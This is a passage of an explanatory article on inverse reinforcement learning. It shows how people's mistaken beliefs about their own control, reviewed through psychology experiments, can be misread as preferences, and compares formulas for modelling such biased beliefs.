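# Modelling people's overestimation of control when inferring their rewards from behaviour

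## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a set of numbers for how good each outcome is, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

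Engineers use IRL when a reward function is hard to specify by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application is in Google Maps, where a team used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it does not much matter whether the inferred reward function matches a person's real preferences when the aim is only to copy what they do. The match matters a great deal when the aim is to find out what the person wants.

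People act on their beliefs, and some of those beliefs are wrong. One well-known error is the illusion of control, the belief that one's actions determine outcomes more than they do. Someone under this illusion may take a risk that serves their own goals badly. A person or system that infers rewards from this behaviour without recognising the error will mistake it for a preference.

### The decision problem

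IRL models the person's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the person is in a state s and takes an action a. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. The reward r(s, a, s′) is how much that step is worth to the person. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 4 two steps away counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24 now. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

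Choosing well in such a process takes more than grabbing the largest immediate reward, because an action also moves the person somewhere, and some places are better to be in than others. The Bellman equation deals with this by defining the value V of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. For each possible next state, it adds the reward for getting there to the discounted value of being there. For each action, it averages these sums, weighting each by its probability, and then takes the largest average. The average for a single action is called Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

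Because V appears on both sides, the equation is usually solved iteratively. The algorithm starts with a guessed value for every state, computes the right-hand side, and uses the results as the next guess, repeating until the values stop changing. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge to a single answer.

A small example will serve throughout. A person stands at a fork. The safe path pays 1. The other path runs along a ledge, which leads to a goal worth 4 with probability 0.7 and to a fall worth −10 with probability 0.3. That 0.3 is the slip probability, the chance that an action has a result other than the one intended. The walk ends after either path, so there is no later value to add and Q is simply the expected reward:

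Q(safe) = 1

Q(ledge) = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−10) = −0.2

A person who knows these odds and never errs takes the safe path every time.

### Choice with mistakes

Real people are less regular than that. A model of perfect optimality gives zero probability to even one walk along the ledge, so a single lapse would lead the observer to rule out the person's true reward function for good. Most work in IRL therefore uses a softer rule. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

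π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, trace the rule to work by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list it among the field's three most common assumptions about behaviour, along with perfect optimality and causal entropy maximisation, which is closely related to the rule.

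The constant β sets how strongly the person's choices depend on value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it the rationality constant. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimality. At the fork the two values differ by 1.2, so the chance of taking the ledge is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2β)), which is 50% at β = 0, 23% at β = 1, 8% at β = 2 and about 0.2% at β = 5. The rest of the example uses β = 1, so a person with accurate beliefs takes the ledge on 23% of walks.

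Two properties of the formula matter later. First, β appears only multiplied by Q, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The size of a reward can therefore be interpreted only once β is fixed. Second, Boltzmann noise never makes the better of two actions less likely than the worse one, however noisy the person is.

Researchers disagree about what the randomness represents. In much of the IRL literature, it represents error. Economists, who arrived at the same formula independently, mostly assume that the person always picks the best action but has passing reasons that the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that this assumption leads to the Boltzmann formula if those reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. In problems with many steps, the two interpretations give slightly different versions of Q because they differ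 on how the person values later choices. They give the same Q at the fork, where there are no later choices.

### Running the model backwards

A behavioural model is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses this model to look for the reward function under which the observed behaviour would have been likely.

Suppose the observer knows that the safe path is worth 1 and the fall −10, and wants to find g, the value of the goal. Then Q(ledge) = 0.7g − 3, and under the Boltzmann rule the chance of taking the ledge is 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 0.7g)). Maximum likelihood picks the g that makes the data most probable. If the person took the ledge k times out of N, that is the g at which the predicted chance equals k/N. For 23 times out of 100, the estimate is g = 3.99, which matches the true value apart from rounding.

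Larger problems have no such shortcut. The algorithm has to try a reward function, solve the Bellman equation for it, compare the predicted behaviour with the recorded behaviour, adjust the rewards and start again. Each trial requires solving a complete planning problem, which requires a transition function.

Maximum likelihood returns one answer however thin the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping a probability for every candidate instead. They start from a prior, the observer's probabilities before seeing anything, and apply Bayes' theorem:

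P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

Suppose the goal is worth either 4 or 8, and the observer initially considers the two equally likely. A person takes the ledge 23% of the time if the goal is worth 4 to them, and 83% of the time if it is worth 8. After one walk along the ledge, the probability that the goal is worth 8 rises from 50% to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.23), or 78%. If the person then takes the safe path three times in a row, the probability that it is worth 4 rises to 96%. Nearly twenty years later, this is still the standard method. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the same Boltzmann likelihood with Bayes' theorem, but computes the result in a new way.

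The observer in this example already knew two of the three payoffs. Without that knowledge, if a person took the ledge 23% of the time, the observer could infer only that 0.7 × goal + 0.3 × fall − safe is about −1.2, and infinitely many combinations of payoffs fit. For instance, adding 5 to all three payoffs would not change the behaviour. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, and under most behavioural models it is not. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by assuming some of the payoffs, as in this example.

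### The assumption that beliefs are accurate

The 0.7 assumed in the example represents two probabilities. It is how often people who walk the ledge reach the goal, and also the probability the person had in mind when deciding. Only the second affects the decision. More generally, a policy depends on both a reward function and a transition function. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes both in its notation, with a subscript for each on the Boltzmann policy.

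Another person walks the ledge 60 times in 100. If the payoffs are 1, 4 and −10 and this person knows the odds, noise cannot explain the behaviour, because no β of zero or more gives the worse path a probability above 50%. So either the payoffs are different or the person is wrong about the odds. Each row of this table fits the behaviour equally well, with the safe path worth 1 and β = 1.

| Worth of the goal | Worth of the fall | Believed chance of reaching the goal | Ledge chosen |
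|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | −10 | 0.70 | 60% |
| 4 | −4.6 | 0.70 | 60% |
| 4 | −10 | 0.815 | 60% |

More walks at the same fork would not help to tell the rows apart, even though the people they describe need different things. A guide would help the third person by telling them the true odds, but the first person already knows the odds and wants the goal enough to accept them.

Economists ran into the same problem with real experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, worked through six imaginary proposers, combining two sets of preferences (one purely selfish, one fair-minded) with three sets of beliefs about which offers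 the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, but two of those four are selfish and do so because they expect a low offer to be rejected. Only one proposer offers less than half, a quarter of the money. This proposer is selfish and thinks even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of being accepted.

Standard IRL avoids the difficulty by assuming that the person's beliefs are true. Ramachandran and Amir define the task as finding the reward function "given the dynamics of the system", and their model uses the same transition function for how the world changes and for how the expert plans. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also holds the transition probabilities fixed while inferring the reward, except in an appendix on inferring both.

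The assumption is easier to overlook because some transition probabilities cancel out of the Bayesian calculation. The full probability of a record of behaviour includes the chance of each state that followed each action. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that these factors cancel because they are the same for every candidate reward function. The probabilities inside Q, which are the ones the person planned with, do not cancel. At the fork, whether the person actually fell is no evidence about the worth of the goal, but how likely they thought a fall was affects every estimate of it.

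In economics this assumption is called rational expectations. The term comes from Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, who made the weaker claim that firms' expectations tend to scatter around the prediction of the correct theory. He said explicitly that this did not make individual entrepreneurs' predictions perfect or all alike. The version used to infer an individual's preferences is stricter. Rawat and Rust define it as subjective beliefs that equal the actual transition probabilities, and call it a strong identifying assumption. It is convenient because the observer can estimate the transition function from data on what happens in the world, treat it as known, and infer only the reward. Without it, choices alone cannot in general reveal both beliefs and rewards. "Model-free" IRL methods, which never estimate a transition function, also rely on the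 assumption. Rawat and Rust observe that these methods take accurate beliefs for granted because they use the outcomes that actually followed in place of the outcomes the person expected.

Someone who has walked the ledge five hundred times probably knows how often people slip there. But Manski found it implausible in general to assume that people know the odds, because a person trying to learn them faces the same problems as a researcher: limited data, and more than one way to interpret them. For example, young people deciding whether to stay in education have to estimate what it will earn them, and labour economists with large datasets still disagree about that. Even on the ledge, about 15% of people who have walked it ten times will have fallen once or not at all, and they could reasonably conclude that it is much safer than it is.

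Others will have been unlucky and think it more dangerous than it is. Muth argued that scattered errors like these have a negligible combined effect on a whole market, as long as one firm's error is not strongly correlated with the others'. This argument doesn't help an observer studying one person, and it fails even for a crowd if most people err in the same direction, as they would if they commonly overestimated their own control.

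## What overestimating control means, and the evidence that people do it

Psychologists have studied overestimated control since the 1970s. Large recent experiments have confirmed some of the early findings and contradicted others. The results are hard to compare because "control" can mean different things.

### Two measures of control

The simpler measure is the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome. Psychologists call it ΔP:

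ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a light comes on 75% of the time when someone presses a button, and 75% of the time when they don't. Then ΔP = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the button has no effect on the light, even though the light usually follows a press. If the light came on only 25% of the time without a press, ΔP would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. At the fork, taking the ledge instead of the safe path raises the chance of reaching the goal from 0 to 0.7, so ΔP for the goal is 0.7.

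ΔP deals with one outcome at a time. Mutual information deals with every possible next state at once. It measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what happens next:

I(A; S′) = Σₐ p(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) log₂ [ P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s) ]

Here p(a) is how often the person takes each action, and P(s′ | s) is the probability of each next state averaged over those actions. The result is in bits, and it is zero if the action doesn't affect the probabilities. With two actions taken equally often, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when you can always tell from the next state which action the person took.

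Suppose someone already on the ledge can steer towards the goal or towards the drop, and each attempt has a 0.3 probability of slipping and going the other way. If they steer each way half the time, they reach the goal half the time. Each action then contributes 0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.12 bits, so the average is also 0.12 bits. The table compares this with other slip probabilities. ΔP is the chance of reaching the goal when steering towards it, minus the chance when steering towards the drop.

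| Slip probability | ΔP for the goal | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 1 bit |

A person who believes the slip probability is 0.1 when it is 0.3 overestimates control on both measures. But the two measures can give different results. At the fork, mutual information is 1 bit whatever the slip probability, because anyone who reaches the goal or falls must have taken the ledge. A person who thinks the ledge leads to the goal with probability 0.815, when the true probability is 0.7, overestimates ΔP for the goal but is right about the mutual information. They also underestimate how much taking the ledge raises the chance of a fall. A claim that someone overestimates control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the actions and outcomes.

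Both ideas appear in current research. Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2025), in *The resource elasticity of control*, distinguish work that defines controllability by how far actions change the probability of a reward from work that defines it by how well actions predict the next state, rewarding or not. They use the first definition because people are unlikely to pay for control that brings them no extra reward. (Someone who did enjoy control for its own sake would have an unusual preference, not a false belief.)

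The psychologist Ellen Langer, who named the illusion of control in 1975, defined it differently again, as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the facts justify. Someone who overestimates how often the light comes on, believing it does so 90% of the time with or without a press, fits this definition. But they also believe, correctly, that ΔP is zero, meaning they have no control over the light.

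### Choosing a lottery ticket

In Langer's best-known experiment, some people chose a lottery ticket and others received one at random. Every ticket had the same chance of winning. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back, the choosers wanted $8.67 and the others $1.96. Choosers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell. Langer concluded that choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win.

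That conclusion doesn't follow from the prices. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the tickets featured football players, letters or symbols, so the choosers may have liked theirs more. The choosers may also have expected to feel worse about selling a winning ticket they had picked themselves. If either explanation is right, Langer mistook a preference for a belief, which is the reverse of the error that worries IRL researchers.

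Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In the first seven, all lotteries, people who chose their own numbers or colours felt no more likely to win than people who received them at random. In the five of these that involved betting, choosers also bet no more than non-choosers. A later experiment checked whether bets could reveal a sense of control. When each of six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet an average of 18 cents of a 50-cent bonus. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that choosing really helped, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20.

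A difference did appear when the team asked people to estimate probabilities. In one experiment, one of three identical boxes contained a dollar. People who had chosen a box gave it a 35.6% chance of winning on average, and people who had received one at random gave theirs 32.1%. But this gap could appear even if choosing a box didn't change anyone's estimate. Suppose one person in five has always thought that a particular box has a 50% chance, while everyone else says one third. If people can choose, that fifth will pick the box they favour, and the average estimate for people's own boxes will be 0.8 × 33.3% + 0.2 × 50% = 36.7%. If the boxes are handed out at random, the average will be 33.3%.

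The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. About a third of these people in one experiment and a quarter in the other already thought the boxes had unequal chances, although they had been told the chances were equal. Choosing did not strengthen these beliefs. In the first of these experiments, people's estimate for the box they thought likeliest to win averaged 39.9% before choosing and 38.4% afterwards.

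Monson and colleagues repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. Estimates were unequal for 22.0% of those who had chosen a box, 22.2% of those who had been given one, and 20.7% of those who had not yet chosen or been given one. Comparing the first two groups, the data were 50 times more likely if choosing made no difference than if it did. Comparing the first and third, they were 22 times more likely. Economists have also looked for the effect with real money at stake. *Click’n’Roll* reports separate tests of letting people choose the lottery and letting them control how the uncertainty is resolved. Neither produced an illusion of control.

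These results count against the theory that choosing causes an illusion of control, but they do not show that the illusion is absent. Someone who thinks one box is luckier than another wrongly believes that their choice affects their chance of winning. For an observer inferring rewards, it matters little whether this belief came from making the choice or from a lifelong superstition. It matters more that only a minority held it, because a model that gave everybody the same exaggerated sense of control would be wrong about most of the people in these experiments.

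Choice is also only one of the proposed causes. In a 1999 review that IRL papers cite, the psychologist Suzanne Thompson describes the illusion as more common in familiar situations and when people know which outcome they want, and as stronger when feedback emphasises their successes. The box experiments did not test these ideas, because they involved a single unfamiliar choice with no feedback before the estimate.

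### Pressing a button

Another line of research focuses on feedback. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose on each trial whether to press a button, then watch whether a light came on. The button had no effect on the light. According to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, students without depression systematically overestimated their control over the light, while mildly depressed students were better at noticing that they had none.

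According to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, people's ratings of control follow even quite small changes in ΔP. But people overestimate their control when ΔP is zero and the outcome is frequent. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not they press the button, they report at least moderate control over it, whereas if it rarely comes on, they correctly rate their control as close to zero. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports the same rise in ratings with frequent outcomes, both in patients and in a comparison group.

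One reason may be that people who want the light on press the button often. Someone who presses on 36 of 40 trials will see the light follow a press by coincidence about 27 times, but will have only four trials from which to estimate the second term of ΔP, the probability that the light comes on without a press.

Chance can also make a useless button look effective. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) suggest that people may be sensitive to real patterns in their observations, including those that arise by luck. Suppose a light has a 50% chance of coming on in each trial, whether or not a person presses the button, and the person presses on 10 trials and refrains on 10. There is a 25% chance that the light will come on at least 20 percentage points more often with a press than without. The opposite pattern is equally likely, and it would also look like control because the button would seem to keep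 the light off. If people count both patterns as control, chance differences in either direction raise their estimate of how much control they have.

The order of successes may matter as well as their number. In a 1975 experiment by Langer and Jane Roth, people guessed 30 coin tosses and were right exactly 15 times, because the experimenters had fixed the results. Those whose correct guesses came mostly at the beginning rated their ability to predict the coin higher. Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated this online with 289 people in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2022). People whose wins came early remembered about 1.5 more correct guesses than those whose wins came late, and expected about 6 more in the next 100. Only the difference in memory was statistically significant after correction for testing five questions. The effects were less than half the size reported by an earlier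 meta-analysis, which pooled only four studies with 312 people in total.

Alloy and Abramson's famous claim that depressed people judge their control more accurately has held up less well. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave a similar task to 246 online workers and 134 students and found no link between depressive symptoms and illusory control. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* found that depressed and non-depressed people misjudged their control alike. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser* objected that Dev and colleagues had repeated only the second of the four 1979 experiments, the one with the least robust findings, and said that the effect occurs only under certain conditions.

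One of those conditions means the non-depressed students may have been right. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes work by Rachel Msetfi and colleagues, who found the difference between depressed and non-depressed people only when the light came on often and the gaps between trials were long. During a gap nobody can press the button, and the light stays off. Suppose a person has 20 trials with a press and 20 without, and the light comes on 15 times in each set. Counting only the trials, ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. If the person also counts 20 gaps as occasions without a press, the light has come on in 15 of 40 such occasions, and ΔP is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. The experimenter and the participant can therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about control.

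### When people have a lot of control

In most of these experiments people had no control, so almost any error in their estimates counted as overestimation. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore included situations in which people did have control. *The illusion of the illusion of control*, by Collins, describes a task in which clicking a mouse changed the colour of a screen on a certain percentage of attempts. People tended to overestimate their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time. They underestimated it at 85% and were accurate at 100%.

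These data call for some caution because journals have retracted other papers by Francesca Gino over concerns about their data, and Gino handled all the data files for this one, Don Moore writes in *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, Many Co-Authors' page on where the paper's data came from. Moore also reports that the results of a direct replication of the second of the paper's three studies largely agree with the original.

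Gino and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's imperfect estimates of their control. Even a sensible learner would make such errors. Someone who starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and then sees limited evidence, will estimate a rate between the observed one and 50%. After 3 successes in 20 clicks, Bayes' theorem gives a best estimate of 4/22, or 18%, which is above the observed 15%. After 17 successes, it gives 18/22, or 82%, which is below the observed 85%.

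A behavioural model that always exaggerates control would predict too much confidence in the 85% case, where people had too little. It is also unclear which way people would err on the ledge. Its probability of success, 0.7, lies between the 15% at which people overestimated their control and the 85% at which they underestimated it, and the results don't show where overestimation changes to underestimation.

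### From ratings to plans

IRL requires a model of the beliefs people act on, and a rating of control only partly reveals those beliefs. Someone who correctly rates their control over a light as 40% might think it comes on 70% of the time when they press and 30% when they don't, or 40% when they press and never when they don't. ΔP is the same in both cases, but the light comes on much more often in the first, so a planner needs both probabilities.

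Some experiments connect beliefs about control with behaviour. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people felt more control over a light if they saw it come on more often, and those who felt more control kept going for longer as their rewards shrank. An observer who assumed that everyone's beliefs were accurate might conclude that the people who kept going for longer valued the rewards more.

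Solomyak and colleagues went further and estimated beliefs from choices. Their 514 participants travelled between locations on imaginary planets, looking for treasure worth 150 coins. They could walk for free to the nearest location, which usually had no treasure, or buy one to three tickets for a chance to board a vehicle to the place they wanted. One ticket cost 40 coins, so it was worth buying only if it raised the chance of reaching the treasure by more than 40/150, or about 27 percentage points. Some planets usually required only one ticket, some required three, and on the rest even three rarely helped. Participants had to work out the kind of planet from the results of their trips.

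On the planets where tickets rarely helped, people still bought at least one on 47% of trips. Some of this was reasonable exploration. The researchers fitted a learning model to each person's choices, with a number for how much control the person expected before arriving. People who expected more control wasted more on tickets where control was low. The model also allowed for a simple preference for buying one, two or three tickets, which might otherwise have been mistaken for a belief about control.

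The researchers used a separate number to describe how much each person expected extra tickets to increase their control, which they call the elasticity of control. This number was nearly unrelated to the first, so someone can be right about how much control is possible and wrong about how much effort it takes. A walker might know that great care makes the ledge safe but misjudge how much care is enough. According to the journal's assessment, there is solid evidence that people learn about elasticity, but incomplete evidence that this differs from more general learning.

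This experiment is the closest of these to what IRL requires, but it had an advantage that IRL lacks. The researchers set the treasure's value and the ticket prices, so they could treat the rewards as largely known and infer participants' beliefs. Each trip was also short, and its result was visible at the end. Participants did not have to plan a long series of actions in which each step determined the options at the next.

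Small errors can grow over such a series. Suppose the ledge takes ten steps, each with a 3.5% chance of a fall. The chance of getting across is 0.965 to the tenth power, or about 70%. A person who believes the risk is 2% per step, and multiplies correctly, expects to get across 82% of the time. Another person might judge the crossing only as a whole, or might misjudge the risk per step and also multiply wrongly. Experiments with button presses and lottery tickets cannot distinguish these people, because each trial has only one step.

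## Formulas for a biased belief about control

To allow for the illusion of control, an observer needs a rule that turns the true transition function, P, into the believed one, P̂. The rest of the planning model can stay the same, with the person solving the Bellman equation using P̂ instead of P. The false belief changes the person's plan, but outcomes still follow P, so someone who expects to fall on 10% of their walks along the ledge will actually fall on 30% of them.

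The observer could try to estimate the believed probabilities from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study that did this for professional tennis players and attributed their suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. But even a small problem can have hundreds of probabilities to estimate. A formula reduces them to one or two numbers, though the observer must assume what shape the error takes.

### Raising probabilities to a power

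Chan and colleagues raise each true probability to a power n, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1 again:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σₛ″ P(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

On the ledge with n = 2, the goal gets a weight of 0.7² = 0.49 and the fall gets 0.3² = 0.09, so the believed chance of reaching the goal is 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845. With n = 3 it is 0.927. With n = 1 the belief is accurate, and with n = 0.5 it drops to 0.604. We call n a sharpening exponent because values above 1 make likely outcomes seem more likely. The person who walked the ledge 60 times in 100 because they put their chances at 0.815 has an n of about 1.75.

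According to Chan and colleagues, as n goes to infinity, the person acts as if the world were deterministic, and as n goes to 0, they act as if every possible next state were equally likely. The first limit doesn't hold for a fair coin, which stays at 50–50 for every n. The second covers only possible states because an outcome with a true probability of zero stays at zero for any n above 0. The formula therefore can't describe somebody who believes in an effect that never happens.

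Chan and colleagues use the formula in, among other places, a simulated five-by-five grid of ice, holes and rewards. A person who tries to move in one direction succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise slides in one of the two adjacent directions. If each adjacent direction has probability 0.1, a person with n = 2 expects to move in the intended direction 97% of the time.

The formula uses only the probabilities, so it is easy to apply to any problem. Chan and colleagues also use it in randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, where each action leads to one of two states with random probabilities. These actions have no identifiable intended outcome, but the formula still gives a believed transition function.

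This convenience has a drawback. The formula increases confidence in the likeliest outcome, whether or not the person wants it. If the ledge led to the goal with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7, a person with n = 2 would believe the chance was 0.31, and would be too frightened of the ledge. (For optimism, Chan and colleagues use a separate formula, which makes outcomes look likelier the more the person values them.)

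The clicking experiments of Gino, Sharek and Moore are a problem for the formula for the same reason. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 15% of the time and underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time. With n = 2, the formula gives believed rates of 3% and 97%, the opposite of both errors. An n of 0.5 gives 30% and 70%, which matches the direction of both. But an exponent below 1 is supposed to describe someone who sees too much randomness, and the people in the 15% case overestimated their control.

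The believed odds also depend on how the observer divides up outcomes and time. If the observer records falls to the left and falls to the right as different outcomes, each with probability 0.15, the real risk is unchanged. But with n = 2, the believed chance of reaching the goal rises from 0.845 to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.0225) = 0.916. Dividing up time has a larger effect. If crossing the ledge takes ten steps with a 3.5% risk of falling on each, applying n = 2 to every step gives a believed chance of 98.7% of getting across. An exponent estimated with one description of a problem therefore can't be carried over to another.

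### Shrinking the slip probability

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses the power formula in its theoretical part and a simpler method in its grid simulations. The grids measure eight squares by four and contain a goal, lava and a "waypoint", a closer square with a smaller reward. The simulated person slips 30% of the time, moving in a direction other than the one they chose. To give this person an illusion of control, Hong and colleagues make them plan with a slip probability below 0.3.

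Written out, with p for the true slip probability and p̂ for the believed one, the formula is:

P̂(intended state | s, a) = 1 − p̂, with p̂ < p

The unintended states share the remaining p̂, most simply in the same proportions as before.

At a single fork, this predicts the same behaviour as the power formula. For example, a believed slip probability of 0.155 gives the same odds on the ledge as an exponent of 2. The predictions differ when one person faces several risks. The table compares n = 2 with a rule that halves every slip probability, for actions with two possible outcomes.

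| True slip probability | Believed, with n = 2 | Believed, if halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The power formula lowers the largest risk only slightly but reduces the smallest almost to zero. A person who fits the middle column would be fairly careful on a high-risk path and reckless on a low-risk one. An observer who knew the person's rewards could find out which column fits better by watching that person on paths with different risks.

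Halving the slip probability is also less sensitive to how the observer describes the problem. Recording left and right falls separately makes no difference. A person who halves the risk on each of the ten steps expects to get across 84% of the time, compared with 85% if they halve the risk of the whole crossing.

However, the observer has to specify what each action was intended to do. This is obvious in a grid, where a person who chooses "up" means to go up, but actions in Chan and colleagues' random problems have no intended outcome. On the ledge, the intended outcome depends on what the person wants. Someone hoping to land in a lake below would regard reaching the goal as the slip, so an observer who doesn't yet know the person's rewards can't assume which outcome was intended.

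### A belief that changes with experience

Both formulas assume that the person's error never changes. A person with n = 2 believes the odds are 0.845 on their first walk along the ledge and still believes this after five hundred walks. Another approach treats the illusion of control as a prior belief, which the person then corrects with experience.

Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, built a model like this to study depression. They wanted to represent helplessness, the expectation that one's actions will achieve little. In their model, a person who has tried action a N(a) times, and got reward r on N(r, a) of them, believes that the next reward will be r with probability:

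P̂(r | a) = [ α B(r) + N(r, a) ] / [ α + N(a) ]

B(r) is the probability the person gives to reward r before trying anything, and it is the same for every reward. α sets how much experience it takes to change this expectation. If α is tiny, the person expects whatever happened the first time to happen again. If α is huge, they still consider every reward about equally likely, however often they have tried. Huys and colleagues measure belief in control by −log α, so a smaller α means a stronger belief.

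They illustrate this with a slot machine that can pay from 1 to 5. In five pulls it has paid 2 twice and 4 three times. A person with α = 0.1 thinks the next pull has a 59% chance of paying 4 and almost no chance of paying 5. A person with α = 10 puts those chances at 33% for a 4 and 13% for a 5.

Suppose there is a second machine that nobody has tried, and two pulls are left. The person with α = 0.1 should try the new machine, because if it pays well once they can expect it to do so again. Their expected total is 6.66 if they start with the new machine and 6.39 if they start with the old one. For the person with α = 10, one good result is only weak evidence about the next. Their expected total is 6.09 starting with the new machine and 6.14 starting with the old one, so they should start with the old one. A belief in control therefore leads to exploration, and an observer who ignored this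 belief might conclude that the first person likes novelty.

Huys and colleagues tested the model on 17 people without depression and 15 with it, who chose among slot machines in 100 imaginary casino rooms. The model assigned an average probability of 0.54 to the choices people made, compared with 0.48 for a simpler learning rule and 0.37 for chance. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about hopelessness chose as if outcomes were harder to predict. But in simulations, estimates of α tended to be correlated with estimates of how much rewards mattered to the person. To separate the two, the team had to add a second task in which beliefs about control played no part.

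Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025), in *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, applied the same idea to a person's chance of success when they act. In one task, participants imagined meeting a robber on the way home from work, and could hand over their tips or pay a cost to fight. In the other, they could let a factory machine break or pay to try to repair it. Acting had its own chance of success for each robber and machine, between 8% and 92%, which participants had to discover. Doing nothing always led to the loss, so ΔP equalled the chance of success.

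The prior in this model is a beta distribution, which works like a memory of attempts that never took place. Someone who arrives at the ledge with nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure expects to reach the goal 90% of the time. Each real walk adds one to the successes or the failures. If 70% of the real walks succeed, the believed chance is:

(9 + 0.7N) / (10 + N)

This falls to 0.80 after 10 walks, 0.75 after 30 and 0.72 after 90. The remaining error after N walks is 2 / (10 + N), which shrinks with each walk but never reaches zero.

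A biased belief about control fades only in people who walk the ledge, because in Granwald and colleagues' model, as in life, someone who declines to act learns nothing about what would have happened. A person who wrongly thinks the ledge is too dangerous to walk will stay off it and may keep that belief forever, while a person who thinks it is safer than it is will soon collect evidence against that belief. An observer should therefore expect underestimation of control to be more common than overestimation among people with long experience of a place.

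The data from 279 participants mostly support the model, though in the first half of the factory task a belief that never changed fitted people's choices better. Participants seem to have returned to the same prior with each new robber or machine, so someone who has learned the true odds in one situation may be just as overconfident in the next. A version of the model in which learning carried over fitted worse, which is reasonable, since participants knew that the chances changed. A single prior for both tasks also fitted better than separate ones, and people's priors were fairly stable when 101 of them came back about two weeks later.

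The prior can shift, however. In *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, Hew and Bramley had 93 people try to keep a drifting slider inside a target zone by moving two others. Half practised on a version in which their movements had weak and erratic effects. When everyone then got the same good control, this half made about 4.6 fewer moves per round than the other half, even though each round had a new arrangement of causes and effects. A belief may not have been responsible, because people's ratings of their control didn't help to predict how often they moved. People with a larger target zone felt more in control but did not move the sliders more.

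IRL is harder when the person's belief changes than when it is fixed. The observer has to know or guess what the person has already experienced. Planning also becomes harder, because each action may teach the person something that affects later choices. Huys and colleagues' version of the Bellman equation includes the person's record of past results in the state, and this record grows with every pull.

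### When actions make no difference

The power formula doesn't work in situations where people have no control. A formula for the illusion of control ought to work there, since the experiments on the illusion mostly put people in such situations. The power formula uses only each action's own probabilities, so two actions with the same true odds also have the same believed odds, whatever n is.

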